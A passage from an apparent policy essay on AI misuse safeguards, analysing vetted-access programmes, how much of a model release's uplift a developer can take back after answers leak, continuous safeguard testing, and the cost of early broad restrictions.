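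These programmes let a developer refuse follow-up questions from the public while answering them for people whose work it has checked. They are less useful to scientists at small or poorly connected institutions, who may find it hard to qualify. They also don't prevent leaks, since a vetted user can save an answer as easily as anyone else. A leaked answer from a less restricted model may be more dangerous.

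### How far a developer can reverse a release

In his post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes holding laboratory trials only about twice a year. His proposal depends partly on later refusals. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can still tighten the safeguards. He argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He doesn't extend this to releases that developers can't roll back, which would include open-weight models, or to cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

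By tightening its safeguards, a developer can withdraw access but can't undo earlier disclosures. The share of a release's uplift that it can still take back from someone without a substitute is (*a* − *t*) / (*a* − *b*), the same ratio as before. With the weak transcript, the developer can take back 83% of the uplift, so Righetti's argument holds well. With the strong one, it can take back only 17%, so the release is close to irreversible in practice.

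The ratio also depends on how long the developer waits, because people can save more answers every month. Suppose the chance of success with the best available transcript starts at the 1% baseline and rises by half a percentage point a month. A refusal after one month would keep 83% of its value, and one after five months would keep 17%. A refusal after six months, the interval between Righetti's proposed trials, would keep none. The increase would probably slow down as new transcripts repeated what older ones contained, and some projects might always need live assistance. But a delay may still increase what people can do later, even if nobody has attempted an attack yet.

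A developer can act without waiting for a trial. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing its safeguards for as long as the model is available, so that it can respond to a new jailbreak within a month. These tests show whether dangerous answers are getting out, which a company relying only on laboratory trials might learn too late. The company still needs the trials to find out whether those answers help people enough to justify the drawbacks of blocking them.

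Righetti also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed. Good filters can take months to build, and using them early gives a company time to make them block fewer legitimate questions. An early refusal also prevents more successes. In the example where half of attackers have a substitute, a refusal prevents 15 successes per 1,000 if it is in place before the strong transcript exists, and 2.5 if it is added after the leak.

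Anthropic followed this order with Fable 5, starting with very broad restrictions and relaxing them later. A company can correct an excessive refusal by answering the next request, but it can't retrieve a protocol that people have already saved. The early caution still does harm, because a researcher whom the model turns away during an outbreak loses time that no later correction can restore.
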